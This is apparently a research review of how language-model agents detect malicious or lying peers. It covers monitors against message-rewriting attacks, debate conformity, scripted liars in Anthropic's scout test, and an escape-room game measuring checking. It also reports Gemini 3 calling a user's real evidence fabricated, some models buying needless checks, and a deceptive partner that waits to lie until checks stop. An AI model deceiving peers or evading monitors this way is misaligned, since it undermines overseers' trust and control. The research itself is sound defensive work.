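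In tests with four kinds of attack, the monitor caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages. A language model asked to rate the messages caught 50% to 68%. The monitor also flagged 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack and the agents solved the task correctly. On physics questions, the attack that intercepts and rewrites messages succeeded against one team of agents 94.6% of the time without the monitor and 23.5% of the time with it. When there was no attack, the monitor raised the agents' error rate by up to 4.1 percentage points, although He and colleagues put the increase below 2.

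The system removes an agent if the monitor flags more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. In the tests, this rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. Unlike a beta score, which depends on how the agent's work turned out, the record depends only on how its messages looked to the monitor, so valid claims that seem implausible can count against an honest agent.

The malicious agents in these tests also misbehaved persistently. If an agent lied in half its messages, a monitor that caught 85% of lies and wrongly flagged 8% of honest messages would flag about 47% of the agent's messages. The monitor would still block most of the lies, but the agent would stay on the team.

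## Language models given contrary or false reports by their peers

Most language models have no record to consult when a peer sends them a report, so they can only compare it with what they learned in training and with whatever else is in their context. Researchers have tested how models respond when a report conflicts with their own knowledge, at first by showing a model a passage that contradicts what it learned and later by having models argue with one another.

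### When a supplied text contradicts what a model knows

In a typical test, a model reads the sentence "The capital of France is London" and must then name the capital of France. According to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), early models often kept to what they had memorised. Later studies found that large models would follow a coherent text even when it contradicted what they knew. Pham Van and Tran review this work in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), including ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark in which models followed a text more readily when their own prior was weak, as they should under probability theory. ConflictBank, another benchmark from 2024, paired 533,000 claims with evidence. According to *MillStone* (2025), the models tested on it were highly receptive to outside evidence but preferred evidence that fitted what they already knew.

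GRACE, a newer benchmark by Pham Van and Tran, keeps a question fixed and changes only the facts supplied with it, which shows how a model responds to a false text when it could have answered correctly without one. In such cases, Llama-3.1-8B was right only 12% of the time and wrong 20% of the time. It declined to answer the rest, so it often discounted the text without using its own knowledge instead. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger model, was right 8% of the time. When the models first wrote down what they knew about the supplied facts, Llama got 32% of the same questions right and Qwen got 67%.

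Pham Van and Tran also prove that no fixed rule for these conflicts works everywhere. Suppose a model scores 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, and a share π of the texts it reads are right. If it always follows the text, its average score is

π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1.

If the model ignores the text and its memory is right 60% of the time, it scores 0.2 whatever π is. Following the text is better only when π is above 0.6. Every fixed rule's score is a straight-line function of π, and a model that knew π could pick the rule with the highest score at that value. For an agent that hears from peers, π is how often those peers are right, which is what a reputation score is meant to estimate.

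In each conflict, the model also needs evidence about which source is wrong, and the size of the disagreement does not provide it. The AdaCAD method gives a text more weight the more it changes the model's answer. On questions Llama could answer unaided, this raised the share of false texts that led to a wrong answer from 20% to 70%. The disagreement was about equally large whether or not the model had been right.

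### True reports that a model takes for false

Models can also refuse true information. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), two small models, phi4 and Llama 3.2, each judged about 3,300 claims. The table shows how many they accepted.

| Type of claim | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about invented people | 0.5% | 0% |
| New and true, source given | 99% | 65% |
| New and true, no source given | 0% | 0% |

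Neither of these judges would ever accept new information from a peer that cited no source. Both also rejected most legitimate updates to their existing beliefs, even when they had a trusted source and a prompt stating that the source was correct. A test made up only of lies would miss these errors and make both judges look excellent.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of why models repeat false texts in one test and reject true claims in another. GRACE asks a model to answer a question from a text, while these judges had to decide whether to accept a claim. *Task Matters* (2025) describes earlier evidence that models' behaviour when a text contradicts what they know depends on the task, and warns that blindly following a text could be particularly harmful when a model evaluates other work. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) notes that models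 may still rely on their own knowledge even when told to use the text. Robinson and colleagues found a similar split between judging and acting in models that gave harmful advice a negative score but often followed it. An agent may therefore be too strict with a peer's report when reviewing it, but too trusting when it simply receives the same report as input.

News from after a model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends, can easily cause such errors. BugBot's rejection of a valid model name was probably one of them. The news site Storyboard18 reports another case. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 of the date. The model insisted that it was still 2024 and accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them fabrications. It accepted the date only after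 he turned on its search tool, which let it check for itself.

The disagreement began because Gemini lacked some knowledge, but Gemini came to distrust Karpathy's motives and then dismissed his evidence. Other users' accounts suggest that this was not an isolated case. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model often assumes it is in a test and that its surroundings are fake. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes a Gemini model that treated real news from 2026 as part of a hypothetical scenario, although it nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually. These are individual accounts of one company's models, and the doubted source was a person, but the models would presumably also doubt a peer agent with the same news.

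A model may give an outdated answer because it never searched for newer reports, rather than because it rejected them. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* describes how ChatGPT searched the web and correctly answered a question about the January 2026 US attack on Caracas two days after it happened. The article attributes outdated answers to inconsistent decisions about when to search.

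A model could allow for its cutoff if it could tell where its knowledge stopped. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested this ability for use in finance. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance for events after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know the facts for events up to the first quarter of 2023. When asked about those seven quarters, it would have no reason to defer to a better-informed peer. Its developer's stated cutoff was later still, so an operator who relied on that date would also overestimate how recent the model's knowledge was. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) treats sticking to a prior about post-cutoff events as unreliable, because the prior must be outdated or missing.

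### How often peers talk a model out of a correct answer

In a *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The majority's answer usually becomes the group's. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) held debates between models of different ability, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. The table shows the accuracy of the majority vote before and after two rounds of debate.

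| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| One of each model | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

Wynn and colleagues found that debate reduced accuracy on common-sense questions in every group of agents they tested, and that a single weak member could lower the accuracy of two stronger ones. Agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent had given it. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer did not reduce the changes from right to wrong.

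Some of these agents might have changed their answers even without seeing their peers' reports. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five copies of GPT-4o and 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. Of the copies' 5,200 answers, 1,918 were correct. When asked to reconsider without seeing any peer's answer, the copies gave up 452 of those correct answers, or 24%. Attributing every change to peers would therefore overstate their influence.

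In a separate trial from the same starting point, the researchers showed each copy its peers' answers. Of the 1,466 correct answers that had survived this check, the copies replaced 295 (20%) with a peer's wrong answer. Of the 920 wrong answers that had survived it and had at least one correct peer, they replaced 349 (38%) with the correct answer. Copies with wrong answers tended to have less support from their peers, which accounts for part of the gap. After adjusting for that, Hao and colleagues put the rates at 24% for harmful changes and 33% for helpful ones.

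GPT-4o therefore kept most of its settled correct answers, and its peers were somewhat better at correcting it than at misleading it. Wynn and colleagues found the reverse, perhaps because they counted every change and many of their groups included weaker models. Debate brought no benefit in Hao and colleagues' main test, where the majority was right 77.35% of the time whether agents read each other's full reasoning or reconsidered alone.

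Smaller models did worse. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) ran debates between ten copies of models with seven or eight billion parameters. In the worst case, agents abandoned 70% of their previously correct answers, and by another measure they adopted the majority answer up to 85.5% of the time. Conformity was already high when each agent saw only two peers. Debate used two to three times as many tokens as having each agent reconsider its answer alone, and was never more accurate.

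### When giving way is reasonable

An agent can abandon a correct answer without being too trusting of its peers. Suppose an agent and two peers answer a question with four options. Each is right 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. The agent chooses X, and both peers choose Y. If their errors are independent, the odds are 0.6 to 0.133, or 4.5 to 1, in favour of Y. The agent should switch, even though it will sometimes give up a correct answer. But if the two peers always make the same mistakes, their answers count as only one opinion, and the odds are even.

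Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, and debate makes them share more. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured this with groups of three. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right, the group is worth

3/(1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. This gives 3 when the agents' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always succeed or fail together. On questions that had initially divided the group, three debating agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone. In shorter debates, the share of questions on which all three agreed on a wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than without communication. An outside listener that counted their agreement as three reports would be badly overconfident.

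Much of this influence happens before an agent writes any reasoning. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the changes that followed a peer's message were already present in these immediate answers, compared with 22% of the changes an agent made when reconsidering alone. When agents then wrote explanations, they were often justifying decisions they had already made, which limits what an operator can learn from those explanations about why an agent believed a peer.

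A peer's reasons still matter. Hao and colleagues gave models one peer that supported a wrong answer, and varied what the peer sent with the answer. They chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so the rates below are higher than in ordinary debates, but the differences between rows are informative.

| What the peer sent | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
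| Only the wrong answer | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| The answer and text that did not solve the problem | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| The answer and a plausible but wrong argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

Adding empty reasoning to a peer's answer made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to, as if DeepSeek-V4-Flash treated the empty reasoning as evidence against the peer. A plausible argument was the most persuasive message for all three models, and an agent that can't check the argument has no easy way to resist it.

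Training can improve how models use their peers' responses. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compared models trained with and without access to these responses. Those trained with access were individually more accurate at the end of a debate in seven of eight cases. On one set of mathematics problems, a model with eight billion parameters reached 57.8%, compared with 51.5% without this training. The poor results above may therefore partly reflect a lack of such training.

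### What a label does to the same text

Listeners sometimes discount a message only because of who they think wrote it. Chu and Huang cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which both people and language models trusted identical content more when it was labeled human-written than when it was labeled AI-generated. An agent that kept this bias when working with other AI systems would trust all of them less, regardless of what each one knew or wanted.

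Models also favour answers labelled as their own over answers labelled as a peer's. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two messages in a debate without changing their text, so that a peer's answer appeared as the agent's own earlier opinion and the agent's opinion appeared as a peer's. Labelling a message as the agent's own multiplied the probability of the answer it supported, relative to the rival answer, by 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, 3.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 for Gemma-4-E4B. Moving the message within the prompt had almost no effect. All the agents in a group were copies of one model, so a peer's answer was, on average, as good as the agent's own.

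The same researchers then described a peer to the agent in different ways before showing it the peer's message. Here a value of 1 means the description had no effect, and a value below 1 means it made the agent less willing to adopt the peer's answer.

| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor instead of a member of the public | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| A strong track record instead of a poor one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
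| A professor with a poor record instead of no description | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

This is good evidence that language models can discount reports from a less competent peer. They also pay more attention to a peer's record than to its title, as they should. But the researchers gave the models that record in a few words. Zhou and colleagues found that when models had to infer the record from a peer's earlier answers, they went by how convincing the current answer looked, until the researchers separated assessing the record from judging the answer. A peer that writes its own description could also misstate its record, and these agents had no way to check.

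### Four scouts, one of them lying

Anthropic's experiment with four scouts, published in August 2026, tested whether models can identify an unreliable peer without any such description. Each listener made ten to fifteen decisions, and Anthropic varied how often the dishonest scout lied.

If one scout says the north route is fast and another says it is slow, the listener knows only that one of them is wrong. If a third scout also says the route is slow, the first is more likely to be wrong, and the listener can give less weight to its reports about other routes that nobody else has seen.

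Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. One averages all the reports and never learns. The other excludes the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's newest models, kept its accuracy near 0.85, while the accuracy of the models in the Sonnet line fell to 0.62. Guessing between two routes would score 0.5. Newer models closed more of the gap between naive trust and perfect detection, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios.

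The score counts correct decisions and does not directly measure trust. A model might score higher because it remembers reports more accurately or combines them more sensibly, without forming any view of the scouts. Still, it is hard to see how Mythos 5 could keep its score steady as lies became more frequent without discounting the liar in some way.

The scouts were scripts, which makes the test easy to control but removes much of what makes deception hard to handle. A scripted scout gains nothing from its lies, so the listener has no motive to infer. It doesn't tell the truth while the stakes are low and lie once they are high, as the enemy in Sobel's model does, and it doesn't change its behaviour when the listener stops believing it. It also has no accomplice. If two of the four scouts told the same lie, both would contradict an honest scout, and a listener that excluded anyone contradicted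 by two others would drop the honest one. All the listeners were Claude models, so the results do not show how other companies' models would do or whether a model trusts models of its own kind more.

### One member knows the deciding fact

Agents do worse on Anthropic's other test if they make the opposite mistake. The test uses a *hidden profile*, a task psychologists devised to study group decisions. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts they all share favour the worse option, but individual members hold private facts that should settle the choice in favour of the better one.

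Suppose everyone in a group knows that candidate A has more experience and better references than candidate B, and only one member knows that A has lost a licence the job requires. That member has to realise that the fact is decisive and tell the others. The others then have to give it more weight than the view they already agree on.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option by a majority in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. If a majority takes three votes out of four, agents voting at random would reach one for the better option 31% of the time, so discussion mostly made the other groups more confident in the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the models understood the facts well enough.

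Distrust explains only some of these failures. Anthropic notes that in human groups, members either never mention a private fact or fail to press it once a consensus has formed, and a score based on the final vote cannot show whether members kept quiet about the fact or others disbelieved it. An experiment that scripted one member to state the fact clearly would measure how the others respond to it. Hao and colleagues came closer to this in a multiple-choice test where they controlled what four peers said. GPT-4o was right 14% of the time when one peer was correct and three were wrong, compared with 61% when two were correct and 89% when three were. It seems to have relied on how many peers gave each answer, so one correct peer had little effect.

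The hidden-profile test is also limited because every member wanted the group to choose well, so nobody had reason to suspect that another member's private fact was a lie. In a group with mixed motives, a member who alone claims to know something decisive may be trying to mislead the others.

### Why one setting for scepticism cannot fix both

In both of Anthropic's tests, one source may disagree with all the others. The listener should ignore the dissenter when it is a scout, but believe it in the hidden profile test, where it is a colleague. A model that always sided with the majority would do well with the scouts and fail the hidden profile, and a model that always sided with the dissenter would do the opposite.

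Making a model more or less sceptical of all its peers doesn't help. Suppose an agent gives every peer's report the same weight by raising its likelihood ratio to the power w, so that it trusts reports fully at w = 1 and ignores them at w = 0. The agent starts with odds of 2 to 1 that a route is slow, and a lying scout reports that the route is fast, which has a likelihood ratio of 4 if taken at face value. The agent continues to think the route is probably slow only if w is below 0.5. It then joins a hiring group, where the shared facts favour candidate A by 8 to 1 and a colleague's honest report about a licence favours candidate B with a ratio of 20. The agent comes to favour B only if w is above about 0.69, so no single value of w lets it both resist the lie and act on the honest report.

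| Weight w | Belief that the slow route is fast | Belief that B is the better candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 71% |
| 0.6 | 53% | 43% |
| 0.4 | 47% | 29% |

The agent needs a figure below 50% in the middle column and above 50% in the last. It resists the lie only if w is below 0.5 and accepts the fact only if w is above about 0.69. Between those values it gets both wrong. A low weight also makes it ignore the honest scouts, whose reports are as strong as the liar's.

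An agent can get both cases right if it weights each source separately, and the content of the reports helps it do so. The lying scout contradicts others who have observed the same route. The colleague contradicts no one, because the loss of a licence is compatible with A's experience and references. The other three members may all favour A, but they rely on the same shared facts, so their agreement adds little evidence. An agent should therefore ask whether a lone report conflicts with what others have observed or adds something the group did not know, and whether the members of the majority reached their view independently. A liar can exploit this by inventing something that only it could have seen. The agent then has to rely on the source's record and motives or check the claim.

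Encouraging general scepticism in a model can prevent helpful changes of answer as well as harmful ones. Hao and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged independent judgement on the fifth of cases where GPT-4o seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. When the researchers instead used the answer key to select agents that had started with the right answer and were likely to abandon it, the same kind of prompt raised accuracy by about 15 points. That selection required knowing who was right, and an agent in use usually lacks that information.

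Anthropic makes the same point about general scepticism and draws a comparison with human institutions that treat sources differently, such as courts, which discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness. Its results suggest that a model can also get better at telling sources apart, since Mythos 5 did best in both tests. A model that was merely more suspicious than the others should have done well with the scouts and badly in the hiring groups.

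## Games in which checking a partner costs something

In Anthropic's test with four scouts, a listener could compare the scouts' reports without spending anything. Checking another agent's work usually takes time or money, so an agent's willingness to spend either on a check is evidence of how far it trusts the other agent. In June 2026, Chen used this idea to measure how trust between language-model agents forms, breaks and recovers.

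### The escape room

Four agents, A, B, C and D, need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and each agent sees only its own puzzle. For the other puzzles, it sees which agents endorse an answer but not the answer itself. A, B and C run on the model under test, while D is a script whose answers Chen controls.

Each agent starts with four coins. In every round it can do one of three things:

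- It can pass.
- It can pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it for itself.
- It can volunteer a password made up of the endorsed answers, whether or not it has checked them.

A correct password frees every surviving agent, and each keeps its remaining coins as its score. A wrong password kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers in a round, a randomly chosen surviving agent dies. Agents that die or never escape score nothing.

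Suppose A is sure that B's and C's answers are right but thinks D's answer has only a probability q of being right. If A volunteers at once, it gets 4q coins on average. If it checks D's puzzle first and nobody else volunteers, it has a 3/4 chance of surviving the round and escaping with three coins, for an average of 2.25. A should therefore check only if q is below about 56%. If delay carried no risk, A would be certain to keep three coins after checking, so it should check whenever q was below 75%.

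An agent can only infer that D was wrong, either from two conflicting answers to D's puzzle or from a volunteer's death. D always has the fourth puzzle, so Chen can count every check of that puzzle as a check on D.

Some models check more than others regardless of what their partners do, so Chen compares each model with a version of itself that reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier games. The ordinary version carries a written summary from one game to the next. If it checks a reliable team less than the version without memory does, Chen counts the difference as trust.

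### Learning to stop checking

The table shows how many checks A, B and C made between them in an average game, and what share of those checks were on D. It covers only games in which D's answer was right.

| Model | Checks without memory | Checks when D was never wrong | Checks after D was wrong in game 1 | Share on D without memory | Share on D after it was wrong in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
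| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

With a reliable D, the top four models in the table checked roughly 60% to 85% less when they could remember earlier games. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checks fell only from 6.2 to 5.7, which could be due to chance. Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether the small drop for GPT-5.4-mini is statistically significant.

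Most of the drop was in Opus's checks on agents other than D. Multiplying Opus's total checks by the share that were on D suggests that its checks on D fell from about 1.2 a game to 0.2, and its checks on the other agents from about 3.7 to 1.2. The other agents were copies of Opus and presumably reliable too, so the drop is better evidence of trust in the whole team than of trust in D.

Some of it may also reflect better coordination. One Opus agent wrote that earlier games had "established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in which everyone escaped in a single round. A game that ends in one round leaves little time for checks, but the agent that volunteers in that round still has to rely on answers it has not checked.

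Chen argues that a model that had only learned to save coins would check less regardless of D's record. But Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked more when D had been wrong once than when it had never been wrong. Sonnet's total was the same in both conditions, so for Sonnet the argument depends on results from other failure schedules.

### How models respond to failures

When D fails in the first game, the agents don't yet trust it, so the table shows how an early failure hinders trust. To see how failures affect existing trust, Chen had D answer correctly for three games and then wrongly in the next two. Over the games in which D was right, Opus averaged 2.5 checks and Sonnet 2.9, compared with 1.3 and 2.2 when D never failed. The comparison may overstate the effect, because the runs without failures continued until behaviour settled, while the others stopped after 11 games.

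After a single early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used a much larger share of their checks on D. Opus and Sonnet spread theirs across the team about as they would have without memory. Chen describes this as re-checking everyone, which fits Opus better than Sonnet, because Sonnet's total number of checks did not rise.

Checking everyone uses up coins and rounds, so one agent's mistake also hurts the reliable agents. But it can be reasonable when an agent can't tell who was at fault. When a volunteer dies, for example, the agents learn only that some part of the password was wrong.

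The two Claude models did single out D when it failed in consecutive games at the start.

| Games in which D was wrong | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share on D | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 12% | 2.2 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 25% | 2.2 | 25% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.3 | 37% | 2.1 | 24% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.2 | 53% | 2.1 | 57% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.5 | 27% | 2.9 | 39% |
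| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.6 | 59% | 2.2 | 45% |

The models suspected D far more when two failures came in a row at the start than when the two were spread apart. The total number of checks hardly differed, so the timing had more effect on which partners the models checked than on how many checks they made.

A reputation score would not predict this. If each outcome's weight is multiplied by 0.9 after every game, D's beta score after 11 games is 0.80 if it failed in games 1 and 2, and 0.79 if it failed in games 1 and 5, because the later failure has faded less. Chen suggests that the agents' written summaries turn two consecutive failures into a firm conclusion that D is unreliable, but the experiment does not test this. Agents that had relaxed by game 5 may also have found it harder to trace that failure to D.

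Failures in games 4 and 5 had a more mixed effect. Opus's average of 27% includes three games before D had failed. In the last three games, its share of checks on D was 39%, compared with 55% when D had failed in games 1 and 2, as if the good start still counted in D's favour. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite and checked D more in the last three games if it had started with a good record.

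These comparisons rest on few runs. Chen ran each failure schedule ten times per model and the condition without failures five times. Chen also ran at least 50 independent games per model without memory. The evidence that four models learned to check less is fairly strong, but Chen treats the differences between models as descriptive.

### What indecision costs

GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every condition, from 3.80 coins per agent when D was reliable to 2.60 when D failed in the first three games. Gemini 2.5 Flash always had the lowest, between 0.69 and 1.17.

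Across the conditions in which D failed, 84% of GPT-5.1's agents survived, compared with 44% of Flash's. Flash's cautious agents died less often from wrong passwords (less than 1% of them, compared with about 5% of GPT-5.1's) but more often because of failure to volunteer (about 56%, compared with about 11%). These estimates combine the survival rates with Chen's breakdown of the causes of death.

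These results depend on the rules. If delay carried little penalty and a wrong password killed the whole team, Flash's approach might work well. Under the current rules, a volunteer also takes all the risk for no extra reward, so even an agent that trusts its teammates may wait for one of them to go first.

Chen concludes that no single approach to trust is best. But GPT-5.1 won every condition, so the trade-off appears only among the other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.79 coins when D was reliable, almost matching GPT-5.1, but only 1.86 when D failed in games 1 and 5. Sonnet dropped less, from 3.08 to 2.70.

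### Calculating when a check is worth buying

Chen's game measures how much a model checks its partner but sets no standard for how much it should check. In their October 2026 benchmark, Chu and Huang calculate the best decision at every step of 324 scenarios. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or do without it. The prompt states all the costs and the probabilities that govern the partner's performance.

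Let h be everything the model has seen so far, a an action, c its immediate cost and o the feedback that may follow. The expected total cost of the action is

Q(h, a) = E[c given h, a] + Σ P(o given h, a) × V(h, a, o).

The sum runs over all possible feedback. V is the lowest expected cost the model can achieve from the next decision onwards, and it is zero after the third decision. The best action has the lowest Q. Chu and Huang find it by working backwards from the last decision.

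In one scenario, a model must complete a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a large job of type X. For each type, there is a 70% chance that the partner is good at it and succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise, it succeeds 30% of the time. The penalties for failure on the three jobs are 4, 8 and 12. The model can delegate each job to the partner, which carries no penalty in itself, or use a backup that always succeeds but reveals nothing about the partner. The penalties for using the backup are 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, which is then equally likely to be good or bad.

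If the partner succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%. The possible reset lowers this to 72.5%, which gives the partner a 73.5% chance of completing the last job. Delegating that job has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, less than the backup fee of 3.5. If the partner fails at the first job, the expected cost of delegating the last one is 5.88, so the model should pay for the backup.

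Delegating the first job has an expected total cost of 6.63 over all three jobs, compared with 7.54 for using the backup. Part of the advantage comes from what the model learns about the partner. A failure at Y should not affect the last decision, because ability at Y is independent of ability at X.

### Paying for information that changes nothing

The value of information about a partner depends on the alternatives to delegating. Suppose the model in this scenario could give the partner a trial before the Y job. A failed trial would lower the partner's chance of success from 72% to 45% and raise the expected cost of delegating from 2.24 to 4.40. If a backup cost 2.6, the model would switch to it after a failed trial, and the trial would save 0.50 on average. If the backup cost 5, the model would delegate whatever the result, so the trial would be worth nothing.

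Chu and Huang tested seven models this way. The table includes results from 74 scenarios in which the model could test one of two partners, or parts of a task, before work began. Testing was worthwhile in 42 of them.

| Model | Best decisions | Scenarios with all three decisions right | Unnecessary tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
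| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |

DeepSeek and Qwen sometimes gave unreadable answers, which ended the scenario early and lowered their scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second overall but bought 26 of the 32 unnecessary tests, so over-testing was not confined to the weakest models.

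Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 could not have reduced later costs even if they had been free. Others had some value, but less than their price. In one case, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source. The expected total cost was 10.009 without the test and 10.262 with it. Excluding the fee, the cost with the test was 9.962, so the information saved about 0.046. Paying 0.30 for it left the team about 0.25 worse off. Only GPT-5.6 Sol declined the test.

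A model can respond to evidence in the right direction and still choose too much protection. In another scenario, the best policy was to keep a partner on its default contract if its work passed a quality check and move it to a more expensive performance contract if the work failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a pass and an even safer guaranteed contract after a failure. A test based only on whether caution increased after a failure would have scored both models as correct.

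### Learning about a partner by working with it

An agent can also learn about a partner by relying on it, without paying for a separate check. In one scenario, a model chooses between shipping routes suggested by two advisers. For the first job alone, reserving both routes has a slightly lower expected cost (1.837) than relying on one adviser (1.860). But the model then learns only whether at least one route worked, so it can't tell which adviser to trust next time. Over three jobs, reserving both routes at the start has a higher expected cost (9.282) than relying on one adviser first (8.681).

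The benchmark has 15 scenarios in which the best first move costs more up front but provides useful information. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it in all 15, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Yet in seven related scenarios where the model could buy an audit to learn about its partner, Sonnet always did. It seems to have accounted for the value of information when the task offered an explicit check, but not when the information came from ordinary work. Counting the checks an agent buys therefore doesn't fully measure how well it manages trust.

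Better estimates of a partner's reliability may not fix such mistakes. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner. Among the decisions they could compare directly, GPT-6 Luna corrected four errors but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six but made five new ones. Strong models can often estimate a peer's reliability without being given it. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each used earlier rounds to identify the most reliable peer more than 85% of the time, even on graduate-level science questions.

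Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once per model, so their results do not show how much a model's choices vary between runs. The benchmark also rewards skill at calculating probabilities, so a model could do badly because of an arithmetic mistake. Sol's near-perfect score does not show how it would treat a partner if it were not told the partner's odds of success.

### Measures of trust that disagree

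Researchers can also test whether one model trusts another by asking it, offering it an investment, or seeing how easily the other model persuades it. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, compared these measures in conversations between two instances of the same model, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

The researchers tried 24 ways of building trust. In some, the models made small talk or received a prewritten friendly conversation. In others, the listener's instructions described its partner as, for example, a long-time collaborator. The listener then answered an 18-item questionnaire adapted from one that psychologists use for couples, with questions such as "Do I behave in a consistent manner?" It also played investment games with budgets from $10 to $100,000, and answered contentious questions after its partner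 had argued against its usual answer.

Every general method of building trust made the models easier to persuade, even though the partner's arguments stayed the same. The effects on investment were less consistent. DeepSeek invested less in the high-stakes games after some of the trust-building conversations. Combining small talk with an instruction to trust the partner had the greatest effect on persuasion but the least on investment.

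Methods that raised one persuasion score tended to raise the other, and scores within the questionnaire and within the investment games also tended to rise together. Correlations between the three types of measure ranged from weak to strongly negative. A developer who made agents report more trust in each other therefore could not assume that they would also invest more or be easier to persuade.

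The correlations compare methods of building trust, averaged across the three models, so they do not show that a model that reports more trust than others is harder to persuade. The questionnaire may also have measured politeness, because the partner itself asked the questions, and Buyl and colleagues suspect that the models flattered it. None of the measures required a model to give up anything to check its partner, so it remains unclear whether a model that checks its partners less is also easier to persuade.

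### Partners with different goals or beliefs

Most of these tests vary a partner's reliability but not its goals or world model. In Chen's game, D gains nothing from a wrong answer. The partners in Chu and Huang's benchmark mostly succeed or fail with fixed probabilities, though a few scenarios involve incentives or strategic communication. The results are therefore better evidence about distrust of a partner's competence than about distrust of its motives.

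A partner with opposed objectives could behave like the enemy in Sobel's model and wait to lie until the other agents had stopped checking. GPT-5.1 had the best score in every condition Chen tested, but it would be especially vulnerable because it made only 0.4 checks a game with a reliable partner.

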